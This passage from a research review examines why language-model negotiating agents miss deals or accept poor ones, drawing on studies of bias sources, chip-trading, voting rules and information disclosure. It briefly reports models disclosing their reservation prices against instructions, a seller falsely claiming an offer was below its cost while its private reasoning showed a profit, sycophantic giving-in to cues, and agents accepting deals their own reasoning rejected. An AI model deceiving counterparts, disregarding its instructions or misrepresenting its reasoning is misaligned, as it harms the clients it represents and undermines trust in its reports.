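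The paper's title makes the result sound stronger than it is. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but most of the variation between models came from neither. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so "pretraining" here means everything about the base model.

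A check on other models partly answers the second concern. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral base models of the same size. The instruction data was either Tulu-2 or a different set of conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped the models by base model and 0.014 when they grouped them by instruction data.

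### How the two findings fit together

The 2023 comparison measured how much bias a model shows before and after tuning, and the 2025 experiment measured which biases different tuned models share. Tuning can therefore make biases visible while the base model largely determines which ones appear. A base model that rambles or always picks the last option cannot show much bias, but it may once it has been tuned to answer the question.

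But the cross-tuning experiment included no training on human ratings, and ratings can add something the base model lacked. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of five small models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

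The Llama base model did this 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. For Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, the base model's count was between 1% and 4% of the tuned model's. Base models probably know fewer answers, which would lower their counts, but that can hardly explain such large differences. The models' internal activity also pointed to later training, because the pattern that distinguished giving in from resisting was much weaker in those four base models.

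Qwen was the exception. Its base model gave in 5,580 times, more often than the tuned version. Qwen's developers had used tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, though they could not test the explanation.

Pretraining can also influence post-training through the reward model, which developers often train on people's preferences and use to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models take on value biases from the base models they are built on, though enough preference data can narrow the differences. A model could therefore pick up a habit in post-training that came from another model's pretraining.

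### Biases that could cause an impasse

Only one of the 32 biases, anchoring, directly matches one of the five causes of impasse. The table gives average scores from the cross-tuning experiment for anchoring and for the biases closest to three other causes. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

| Bias | Nearest cause of impasse | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
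|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Optimism about outcomes | Overconfidence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Taking credit and shifting blame | Self-serving fairness judgment | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Dismissing outside ideas | Reactive devaluation | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Favouring one's own group | Reactive devaluation | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

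Anchoring depends on the base model, since T5 was more susceptible than OLMo with either set of finetuning data. The evidence for this is thin, because one of the three T5 runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.01 while the other two scored 0.28 and 0.29. The test also has no opponent, so a manager who picks a higher budget after reading "87%" is not making a concession.

For optimism and for dismissing outside ideas, all four averages were close to zero, so the experiment could not trace the source of either bias. Optimism about business outcomes is different from overrating one's chance of beating an opponent. Taking credit for successes is even less like judging that a fair settlement favours one's own client. Favouritism was strongest when each base model was trained on the other's instruction data, which does not fit neatly with either pretraining or later training as the explanation. The experiment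 did not test sacred values, punishing an unfair offer, or devaluing a proposal because an opponent made it.

The endowment effect, valuing something more because one owns it, could also cause an impasse by pushing the bicycle seller's asking price above what the buyer will pay. In OLMo trained on Tulu-2, however, the effect was reversed, at −0.55. The certainty effect could prevent an impasse that overconfidence would otherwise cause, because a plaintiff might accept too low a settlement to avoid the uncertainty of a trial. But the test concerned gains, so it doesn't show how a defendant would choose between a certain payment and the risk of a larger one.

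### What text and ratings could teach

A model could learn anchoring from text without having any goals. Suppose that in the haggling scenes in its training text, bicycles first offered at $90 sell for $65 on average, and those first offered at $75 sell for $60. A model that predicts this text well must give a higher final price after the higher opening price. That prediction is accurate about people, but it becomes a bias when the model negotiates for a buyer, writes what people usually write, and bids more because the seller's opening price was higher.

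A fairness norm could come from text in the same way. If people often propose meeting halfway and call it fair, a model trained on their writing is likely to offer the midpoint, whether or not it has a stake. Text could also teach a self-serving judgment that appears only when the prompt gives the model a side. That is compatible with Pate and colleagues' failure to motivate models that had no side.

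Eagerness to please probably has more to do with training on human ratings than with pretraining. When people compare two answers and prefer the one that agrees with them, training on those preferences rewards agreement. In a negotiation, the opponent's messages often reach the model in the same form as a user's requests, so the model may try to please the opponent it should resist. The results on misleading cues fit this explanation, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and some of the cues were not opinions.

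Ratings could also reward overconfidence. If raters cannot check the facts and prefer the more certain of two answers that are equally likely to be right, training rewards certainty without penalising errors. Forecasts of who will win a debate or lawsuit are hard for raters to check. But the debaters and lawyers in pretraining text are also confident, so a tuned model's confidence alone is not enough to tell whether it came from pretraining or later training.

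### Comparing a base model with its tuned versions

An experimenter could test these ideas by having the same model bargain after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after training on ratings. Because a base model continues text instead of following instructions, the task would be a transcript of the bicycle sale that breaks off before the buyer's reply. A few short, unrelated dialogues at the start would show the format without teaching the model to haggle. The experimenter would compare the probabilities the model gives to accepting and refusing. A control question should check that the model understands the deal, for example by testing whether it rejects a price of $70 for a bicycle it can get elsewhere for $60.

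| After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After ratings | Most likely source of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Biased | Pretraining text |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | Biased | Ratings |
| Unbiased | Biased | Biased | Instruction data, or a hidden effect of pretraining |
| Biased | Less biased | Less biased | Pretraining text, with later training reducing it |

Cross-tuning could resolve the ambiguous third result. If two base models both became anchored after training on one set of instruction data and neither did after training on another, the data would be the source. To test ratings the same way, the experimenter could train some copies of a model on ratings that reward agreement and others on ratings that reward the client's profit, with several seeds for each. If eagerness to please comes from ratings, only the first group should accept more offers that leave the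 client worse off than no deal.

Qwen's exception matters for the choice of base model. If the pretraining text contains writing by tuned models, the base model may have learned their habits, and comparing it with its tuned version would wrongly trace those habits to human text. With a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public, the experimenter could check for such writing.

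## Deal rates of models and people in the same games

A bias in models adds impasses only if people would have reached a deal more often in the same game. In the jersey dispute, three models walked out more often than people did and one never walked out, but the game doesn't state payoffs, so nobody can tell which walkouts were impasses. A game that gives every player's gain in dollars allows a better comparison.

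### Trading chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had people, language models and purpose-built programs play such a game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private, random value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns to make nine proposals, each offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two accept or refuse in private, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to trade. Everyone can see who holds which chips.

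In the study, 216 people played in groups of three and kept the money they gained. Each group played two games with two, three or four colours of chip. Groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both now old) and Bayesian agents then replayed all 144 games. A Bayesian agent is a program that keeps a list of the values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the best average gain for itself. After each acceptance or refusal, it crosses off the values that do not fit.

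An example shows why other players so often refuse such a program's offers. Suppose Ann values red chips at $0.20 each and offers five of them for green chips. She knows only that each of the other two players values a red chip at between $0.10 and $1.00, and she assumes that they accept any trade that gains them money.

| Green chips Ann asks for | Chips given per chip asked | Her gain if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Her average gain |
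|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | $0.50 | 95% | $0.48 |
| 5 | 1.00 | $1.50 | 80% | $1.20 |
| 7 | 0.71 | $2.50 | 56% | $1.39 |

Ann earns the most on average by asking for seven green chips, although nearly half of such offers fail. If Ben, who values red at $0.80, accepts, he and Ann together gain $3.00 at any of these prices, because he values each of the five red chips he receives $0.60 more than she does. Ann gets $0.50 of that gain if she asks for three green chips and $2.50 if she asks for seven, and Ben gets the rest. A group's total gain therefore doesn't measure how generous its proposers were.

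Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the largest total gain possible from reallocating the chips without leaving any player worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, with no statistically significant differences. Gemini did significantly worse than people in games with three or four colours. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and choose one made little difference.

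The gap between these figures and 100% does not measure impasse, because the benchmark assumes that someone who knows every player's values can rearrange the chips at will, whereas the players had nine proposals and had to guess each other's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that even perfectly rational players would fall short of the benchmark.

### Generous offers and refused offers

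GPT-4o matched people's total gain by a different route. The table gives averages for the three-colour game.

| Proposer | Own gain, accepted offers | Own gain, refused offers | Chips given per chip asked, accepted offers | Chips given per chip asked, refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
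| Bayesian agent | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o gave away almost twice as many chips as it got, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Its groups still did as well as the human groups because whatever a proposer gave up went to another member of the group. Among people, refused offers would have earned the proposer about 50% more than accepted ones, so some refusals were a response to greed. GPT-4o's refused offers would have earned it slightly less than its accepted ones in this version of the game, so they seem to have been refused more because the proposer misjudged what the others wanted.

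The Bayesian agents had the most proposals refused but still gained the most. A proposer who is refused loses only a turn and learns from the refusal. If both other players turn down Ann's request for seven green chips, she learns that neither values red above $0.70 and can ask for less next time. A high refusal rate is therefore not a sign of impasse in a game that continues after a refusal.

Two features of the comparison favour the programs. The programs assume that others accept any gain, however small, and the other programs do. People reject lopsided splits in the ultimatum game, so they would probably have refused more of these offers. Also, Qian and colleagues' published algorithm keeps trading until no profitable trade is left. If the experiment ran it in that form, the programs may have had more than nine proposals.

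People and models also played under slightly different conditions. Before a person sent a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models' basic prompt gave them this figure only when they were answering an offer, so as proposers they had to do the arithmetic themselves. That may explain why Gemini's accepted offers in the two-colour game cost it $0.31 on average, even though its prompt told it never to propose a trade at a loss. Part of the models' generosity could be miscalculation, which an experimenter could check by showing them the figure that people saw.

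Qian and colleagues read the people's even swaps as a sign of concern for fairness, but when they asked participants to describe their strategies, 112 answers were about making a profit and 56 about collaborating. An even swap is also the easiest offer to think of. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, proposed swapping one chip for one chip about 90% of the time, which the researchers attributed to lazy, repetitive output rather than fairness. In Ann's case, an even swap of five chips splits the gain equally only because Ben values red at $0.80. If he valued it at $0.60, she would gain $1.50 and he would gain $0.50.

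The researchers suggest that the models may concede so readily because they learned from cooperative dialogues, because they had no training on the results of their bargaining, or because they tend to avoid unequal outcomes. They acknowledge that the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

No group mixed people, models and programs. This matters to anyone who might use such a model, because each copy of GPT-4o gave chips away on its own turns but received them on the others' turns. If it had played with a Bayesian agent, it would probably have kept giving chips away and received far fewer in return.

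### Business students against GPT-5

In PieArena, the benchmark that used the Site Purchase case to screen models, Zhu and colleagues had students at the end of a business-school negotiation course bargain directly with GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. In Main Street, a property sale where price was the only issue, 92.1% of 89 sessions ended in a deal. In Top Talent, a job offer with seven issues, 92.7% of 55 sessions did. Eleven of the 144 sessions ended without a deal, although both cases were designed to have room for one.

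When GPT-5 negotiated with other models, its deal rate was 96.1%. Across the 13 models in the final pool, deal rates ran from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates are weak evidence that people make agreement harder, because the students played GPT-5 in only one of the three cases the models played against each other. Zhu and colleagues screened out models that often failed to close a deal, so the pool's deal rates overstate those of language models in general. An agreement counted only if both sides then filled in matching forms, so some of the failures may have been clerical. Claude Opus 4.5 completed its forms correctly 68.3% of the time, and its errors were often comments added to a correct answer.

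Zhu and colleagues also had 23 pairs of students, and pairs of copies of each model, negotiate another job offer with several issues under the same conditions. They measured, on a common scale, how much the two sides gained together beyond their alternatives. Some models also had an aid that prompted them to track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

| Pair | Joint gain without the aid | Joint gain with the aid |
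|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

GPT-5 found significantly better joint terms than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found significantly worse ones until they had an aid for tracking and planning. This is consistent with those models losing track of the issues, since such an aid should do little to reduce stubbornness. However, with the aid, some of the weaker models made more arithmetic mistakes in cases with several issues, perhaps because they had more text to keep track of.

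Despite the high deal rate, the students did worse than GPT-5 in the property sales. In the sales that closed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain and the students took 39.7%. Counting the failed talks as zero for both sides would still leave GPT-5 with roughly 56% of what was available and the students with 37%. However, the students were always the sellers, and in some earlier experiments buyers did better than sellers regardless of who played each role. In the job negotiation, where students played both roles and had just had a lesson on bargaining over several issues, they took 53.8%, not significantly different from half.

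Some models also agreed to terms worse than walking away. ERNIE 4.5 stayed within its limit only 95.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5%. These two models also had the lowest deal rates. A model can thus miss good deals and accept bad ones, and these errors partly offset each other in the deal rate. Weak arithmetic seems to explain little of this, since GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5.4% of the time yet stayed within its limit 97.8% of the time.

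### Where people and models settle

A house sale shows more clearly how agreement can cost the client money. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of people bargaining over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. The researchers had each of four small OpenAI models play both sides 100 times.

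| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's gain over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $3,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $1,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $0 |

For two of the models, at least half of the sales left the seller no better off than if it hadn't sold, though each one would still raise the deal rate. Shah and colleagues found that three of the models, when selling, often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to. A buyer that knows this price has little reason to offer more.

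The prompt may also have lowered prices. In the instructions that Shah and colleagues print for later versions of the game, the buyer's target is $225,000, which is the seller's limit. If the first version's instructions set the same target, buyers who opened at $225,000 were doing as instructed, and the low prices reflect weak bargaining by sellers rather than a general failure to understand the game.

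People and models also conceded at different paces. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, which can describe someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. Their rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns, a is how sharply the offers shift, and 1.32/|a| is how many turns most of the movement takes. If most of the movement takes two turns out of six, the index is 0.67, and if it takes all six, the index is 0. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72, so both made most of their concessions in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, because it conceded steadily, and 0.58 as a seller. The individual scores are rough because each negotiation lasted only five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit so few offers almost perfectly.

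The models' prices also depended little on which side needed the deal more. In one set of tests, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 both when the seller was under no pressure and when the seller had to get rid of the house in a recession. GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. The outcome depended mostly on the model and on whether the prompt described the house and its neighbours.

Shah and colleagues compared prices and concessions in the house sale but not how often negotiations failed, so their study cannot establish whether models reach impasse more often than people. Models and people bargained over the same bargaining zone in similar numbers of turns but divided it very differently.

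### Deal rate and share of the gain

A client cares about how much an agent wins in each deal as well as how often it reaches one. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe TERMS-Bench, which combines the two. For negotiations with a bargaining zone, they multiply the deal rate by the average share of the zone that the model wins when it agrees. Suppose one agent sells the bicycle, with its $20 zone, in 98% of negotiations and wins 30% of the zone, or $6. It earns its client $5.88 per negotiation on average. Another agent sells in only 80% of negotiations but wins 60% of the zone, or $12, and earns $9.60 on average. The first agent has the higher deal rate but earns its client $3.72 less per negotiation.

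A client cannot easily notice this. The owner of the bicycle sees the money arrive but does not know that the buyer would have paid $60. Even the model's account may not help, since the buyers in the anchoring experiments were about as satisfied after paying more.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including leading systems from the main developers. The strongest closed nearly every possible deal but still differed in how much they won, how well they judged the other side and whether they kept to the rules.

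Each model faced the same 1,800 negotiations against a program with a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a tough or friendly manner. Because the researchers wrote the program, they can calculate the best possible strategy against it and estimate how many failures a skilled bargainer could have avoided. The deal rates of Bergemann and colleagues lacked such an estimate.

The researchers can also give the model the correct odds on the opponent's hidden traits, then the traits themselves, and see how much its results improve at each stage. If a model loses a sale but closes it once told that the buyer's limit is $60, the failure was at least partly due to private information. If it still loses the sale, and the best strategy would have closed it, the failure came from how the model bargains. This is about as close as an experiment can get to isolating the impasses that bias or error causes.

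The fairest way to compare the bargaining failures of people and models would be to have both play against the same programs, with the same limits and deadlines, and let both see the value of each offer before they reply. Some games should have narrow bargaining zones. Comparing pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs could then show how much a model's deal rate depends on having an equally agreeable partner.

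### Failed sales in real markets

Market data suggest that people miss possible deals much more often than models do in the laboratory. In the eBay estimate from the opening section, people missed 37% of the possible deals on the median product, while the models in the bilateral-trade tournament missed between 2% and 14%.

Deal rates on eBay and in model experiments are hard to compare because an eBay buyer can stop replying when she finds the same lamp elsewhere, goes to bed or loses interest. A model in an experiment has no other task, and its instructions usually tell it to negotiate. Nobody has measured how often models would fail to reach a deal on eBay with the same goods and the same freedom to stop replying.

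Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, put agents in a setting closer to a real market. The agents traded on behalf of 69 people and made 186 deals, with more than 500 items for sale. If each deal covered one item, nearly two thirds of the items went unsold, which sounds like a high failure rate.

An item can go unsold without an impasse. Perhaps none of the other 68 people wanted a second-hand toaster at any price its owner would accept, in which case there was no zone of possible agreement and keeping the toaster was correct. Perhaps nobody's agent asked about it, so no negotiation took place. A zone can also disappear during the day, since someone who has just bought one bicycle may no longer want another.

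To count the impasses, the organisers would need to know the lowest price each owner would have accepted and the highest price each possible buyer would have paid when their agents talked. They could then also identify poor sales among the 186 deals. If an agent sold a bicycle to the first bidder for $41 when another participant would have paid $60, the sale would count as a deal even though the owner missed out on up to $19.

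### Imitating people and serving them

How well a model does in these comparisons depends on whether its job is to win for a client or to stand in for a person. Andric calls the first kind of model a solver and the second a sampler. In the chip game, GPT-4o fell short as both. As a solver, it captured less of the available gain than a program that chose offers by a simple rule. As a sampler, it earned as much as people did but made very different offers, so a researcher who looked only at total gain might accept it as a substitute for human players.

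GPT-5 is much better at solving these games, and for that reason it may be poor at simulating how people play them. Suppose a court tests on pairs of models whether compulsory mediation would reduce the number of trials. If the models settle 98% of cases without mediation, it can help settle at most the other 2%, and the court may drop a measure that would have helped people, who settle far less often. If the court uses models that walk out half the time, it may overestimate the benefit. Matching the human settlement rate would still not be enough, because the simulated talks would also have to fail for the same reasons as human talks. A mediator who helps people settle by calming them down would not help two models that have lost track of the issues.

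By contrast, a client choosing a delegate, such as the bicycle's owner, does not care whether it bargains like a person, and would rather it did not hold grudges as a person might. She needs to know how often it misses a sale above $40, how often it sells below $40, and how much of the buyer's $60 it gets, none of which she can learn from a deal rate.

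## Impasses caused by voting rules, disclosure and poor planning

Negotiators with none of the five human biases can still miss a deal that would suit everyone. The rules may let one party prevent that deal from being considered, or an agent may plan badly and waste its last chance to agree. In human talks, these failures are hard to distinguish from those caused by greed or suspicion. This is easier with models because an experimenter can fix every payoff and then change one rule or one piece of information.

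### One offer and three votes

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups and told each copy to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another chose the single plan that would go to a vote, and then all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. The table gives the payoffs in one game.

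| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group the most points. The requester voted no because its group would have lost nine points under that plan, so all three groups got the fallback. The proposer's group got 41 points, though it could have had 51 from the requested plan or 57 from the other compromise.

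A tough bargainer might demand 77 points, hoping the requester gives way. The demand adds 36 points to the fallback if it passes and nothing if it fails, while the other compromise adds a fairly safe 16, so the gamble is worth taking only if the requester has more than a 44% chance of voting for its own loss. Ali's final experiment ran each of 60 games with two versions of the proposer. The requester voted against all 83 offers that would have lost its group points, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed.

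Both versions of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw the table's last column, which gives the number of groups that would gain from each plan. Adding the column raised the number of games that ended in a deal benefiting everyone from 6 to 31 of 60 (95% confidence interval for the increase: 19 to 59 percentage points). The game in the table failed with and without the column.

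The proposer could have counted everything in the extra column itself, so missing information does not explain the failures. The model also knew how to vote, since it had cast all 12 deciding votes correctly in a screening test. But it usually made proposals without allowing for another copy rejecting a loss, although it rejected losses itself when voting. A planning error explains the offers better than hard bargaining does, because a self-interested proposer who thought one step ahead would have chosen the other compromise.

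But the column did not make the model a good planner. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer who picked at random would have offered one of them half the time, about as often as the model did with the column. The model also chose the requested plan more often (17 times) than the compromise that paid its own group more (14 times). Ali acknowledges that the model may simply have picked any plan marked 3. Asking the proposer to predict each vote before it chose a plan could show whether a rejected offer was a gamble, made despite an expected no, or a misjudgment of the voter.

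The rules were also partly responsible for the impasses. In all 60 games, the requester asked for a plan that would have helped all three groups, so putting each request to a vote would probably have produced a deal every time, though Ali did not test this.

### Majority rule and unanimity

In an earlier experiment, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted and only one of eight plans would have helped everyone. Ali ran each game with and without the messages that the representatives attached to their suggestions, which gave 24 votes under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each made one group lose points. Under unanimity, only two passed, both of which helped everyone, and the other 22 votes ended in an impasse.

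The proposers put the one good plan to a vote only twice, and the other representatives never suggested it in 24 counteroffers, so the impasses were not caused by voters rejecting good offers. Ali then replayed the 12 unanimity games from the point where the proposer chose its final offer. The new prompt gave the number of groups that would gain from each plan and told the proposer to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. The proposer chose the good plan nine times, compared with once under the ordinary instructions. The replays did not include votes on these offers.

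People also form coalitions that leave someone out. In *Voting Rules in Multilateral Bargaining* (2018), Tremewan and Vanberg report that most of their three-person games ended with the smallest coalition that could pass a deal, and that requiring unanimity led to longer delays. Their participants had no strict rules on when to make offers, so a group that rejected one offer could try another. Ali's proposers had only one final offer, so leaving someone out lost them the deal.

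Ali's paper is a single-author preprint. Each experiment used the same model in all three roles, with public payoffs and a fixed menu of plans. Nobody has tested whether the extra column would help a group of different models, or representatives who could write their own proposals.

### When agents know each other's exact values

Better information about the other side should make good deals easier to find, but it also shows an agent how much it can demand. In the preprint *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three games, with each model playing against copies of itself. In the trading game, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. The highest bid was paired with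 the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least the asking price.

Under coarse disclosure, agents learned how the others ranked the goods or how their values compared. In the bargaining game, they learned only that a profitable price existed. Under full disclosure, agents learned every exact value. At each level of disclosure, a model played 90 trading games, 30 auctions, and 30 bargaining games for each message limit.

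The table shows the change from coarse to full disclosure. The trading and auction figures are the share of the largest possible joint gain that the agents achieved. The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split, less for an unequal one and 0 for no deal. For the bicycle, with limits of $40 and $60, a price of $50 would score 1 and $41 would score 0.19.

| Model | Trading | Bargaining, six messages | Auction |
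|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | – | lower | lower |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% → 88% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 99% → 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69% → 79% | higher | lower |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% → 91% | 0.71 → 0.83 | lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | higher | 97% → 78% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | mixed | higher | higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 86% | higher | 94% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | lower | higher | 95% → 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | higher | higher | lower |
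| Grok 4.7 | lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97% → 62% |

Full disclosure worsened results for nine of the ten models in the auction. The auction still paired buyers and sellers well enough that trades between all the profitable pairs would have captured more than 99% of the possible gain. But sellers set their asking prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with nine of the ten, so some profitable pairs did not trade.

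Full disclosure caused the largest losses in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin. In those markets, it reduced gains for nine models and left Claude Sonnet 5's unchanged. Agents who can see the whole bargaining zone may each try to take most of it, even though a wide zone usually makes agreement easier.

This is a familiar human kind of hard bargaining, and it need not be irrational. Suppose the bicycle seller knows that her buyer's limit is $60 and asks for exactly that, while he knows that her limit is $40 and bids exactly that. Two rational traders could get stuck there, because a trade would require him to bid $60 or her to ask $40, and whoever moved alone would gain nothing. The auction has only one round, so they have no chance to discover that they have both asked for too much.

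In the bargaining game, which allowed counteroffers, disclosing exact values could prevent impasses. With a six-message limit, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but its score fell because the agreements were so lopsided. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did. With a four-message limit, GPT-5.1's agreement rate likewise rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A lower score can therefore mean less equal deals rather than fewer deals.

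In the trading game, the effect of disclosing exact values depended on what had limited the agents' gains. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total. In markets that gave the second agent to move more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation under full disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 instead used the exact values to find better swaps, and both sides gained.

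Adding a mediator helps separate motive from ability. For four of the models, a third copy proposed one swap to maximise the total gain, and the two traders could only accept or reject it. With exact values, the results were close to the maximum. In the same markets, agents who negotiated directly with exact values did worse than agents with coarse information. This suggests that these models can find the best swap, and that the instruction to pursue their own gain led them away from it. The evidence is not conclusive because the goal, prompt and rules all changed together.

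Erdogan and colleagues ran all the main experiments at low reasoning effort, and their margins of error do not account for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. With more reasoning, some agents might anticipate that the other side would also demand too much.

### A loss accepted by mistake

In one of the bargaining games, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $35 and a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer had a value of $41.40. Both knew that a profitable price existed, but neither knew the other's figure. The seller asked $70, the buyer bid $32, and the seller came down to $55. The buyer could then only accept or reject. It accepted, although in its private explanation it calculated a loss of $13.60 and concluded that it should reject. A safeguard in the software blocked the sale, so both sides got nothing.

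The failed sale was an impasse because any price between $35 and $41.40 would have suited both sides. The buyer's mistake did not cause it, since the correct move, rejection, would also have ended without a sale. The seller's last price was reasonable. The prompt said that buyers' values were equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 and $100, and the seller knew that this buyer's value was above $35. Setting aside whatever the $32 bid revealed, a final offer of p dollars earns the seller (p − 35) × (100 − p)/65 on average, which is highest at $67.50. The seller asked for less than that, so private information alone is enough to explain the failed sale.

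Accepting a loss was a separate error. Across 270 bargaining games between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, buyers and sellers tried to accept one 13 times. Eight attempts came when they knew nothing about the other side's value, five under coarse disclosure and none under full disclosure. In 11 of the 13, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its explanation. The reply format may be partly responsible. It listed the decision before the explanation, so the model may have written "accept" before doing the arithmetic. An experimenter could test this by reversing the order.

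Without the safeguard, these 13 mistakes would have raised the deal rate. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but agents accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. Records can also count agreements as failures. For *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a program searched transcripts of 30 negotiations by a small Llama model and recorded three failures, but the researchers read those three and found that two were real agreements. In one, the model had written ACCEPT, but not on a line of its own as the program required.

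Another dialogue from the disclosure study shows hard bargaining and poor planning in the same negotiation. A GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of $26.60 faced a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40, and neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered $25, and the seller claimed that this was below its cost, although it noted a profit of $2.60 in its private explanation. Such a bluff can work while the other side can still raise its bid, and the buyer did raise its offer to $26. But the seller rejected $26 in the last message, when no higher bid was possible, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and lost a profit of $3.60. A bargainer who remembered why it was bluffing would have accepted. The seller may have been staying consistent with its earlier claim, or it may have made an arithmetic mistake.

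### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can also understand the other side and still use that knowledge poorly. Cosentino and colleagues had Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some versions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per version and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a score of 0 is as bad for a side as walking away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

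| Who received the summary | Buyer's score, Qwen | Seller's score, Qwen | No deal, Qwen | No deal, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 8% |

When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer benefited. Sellers moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return, although the prompt had told informed agents never to concede for free. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior sold at almost the same price as those who kept them, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

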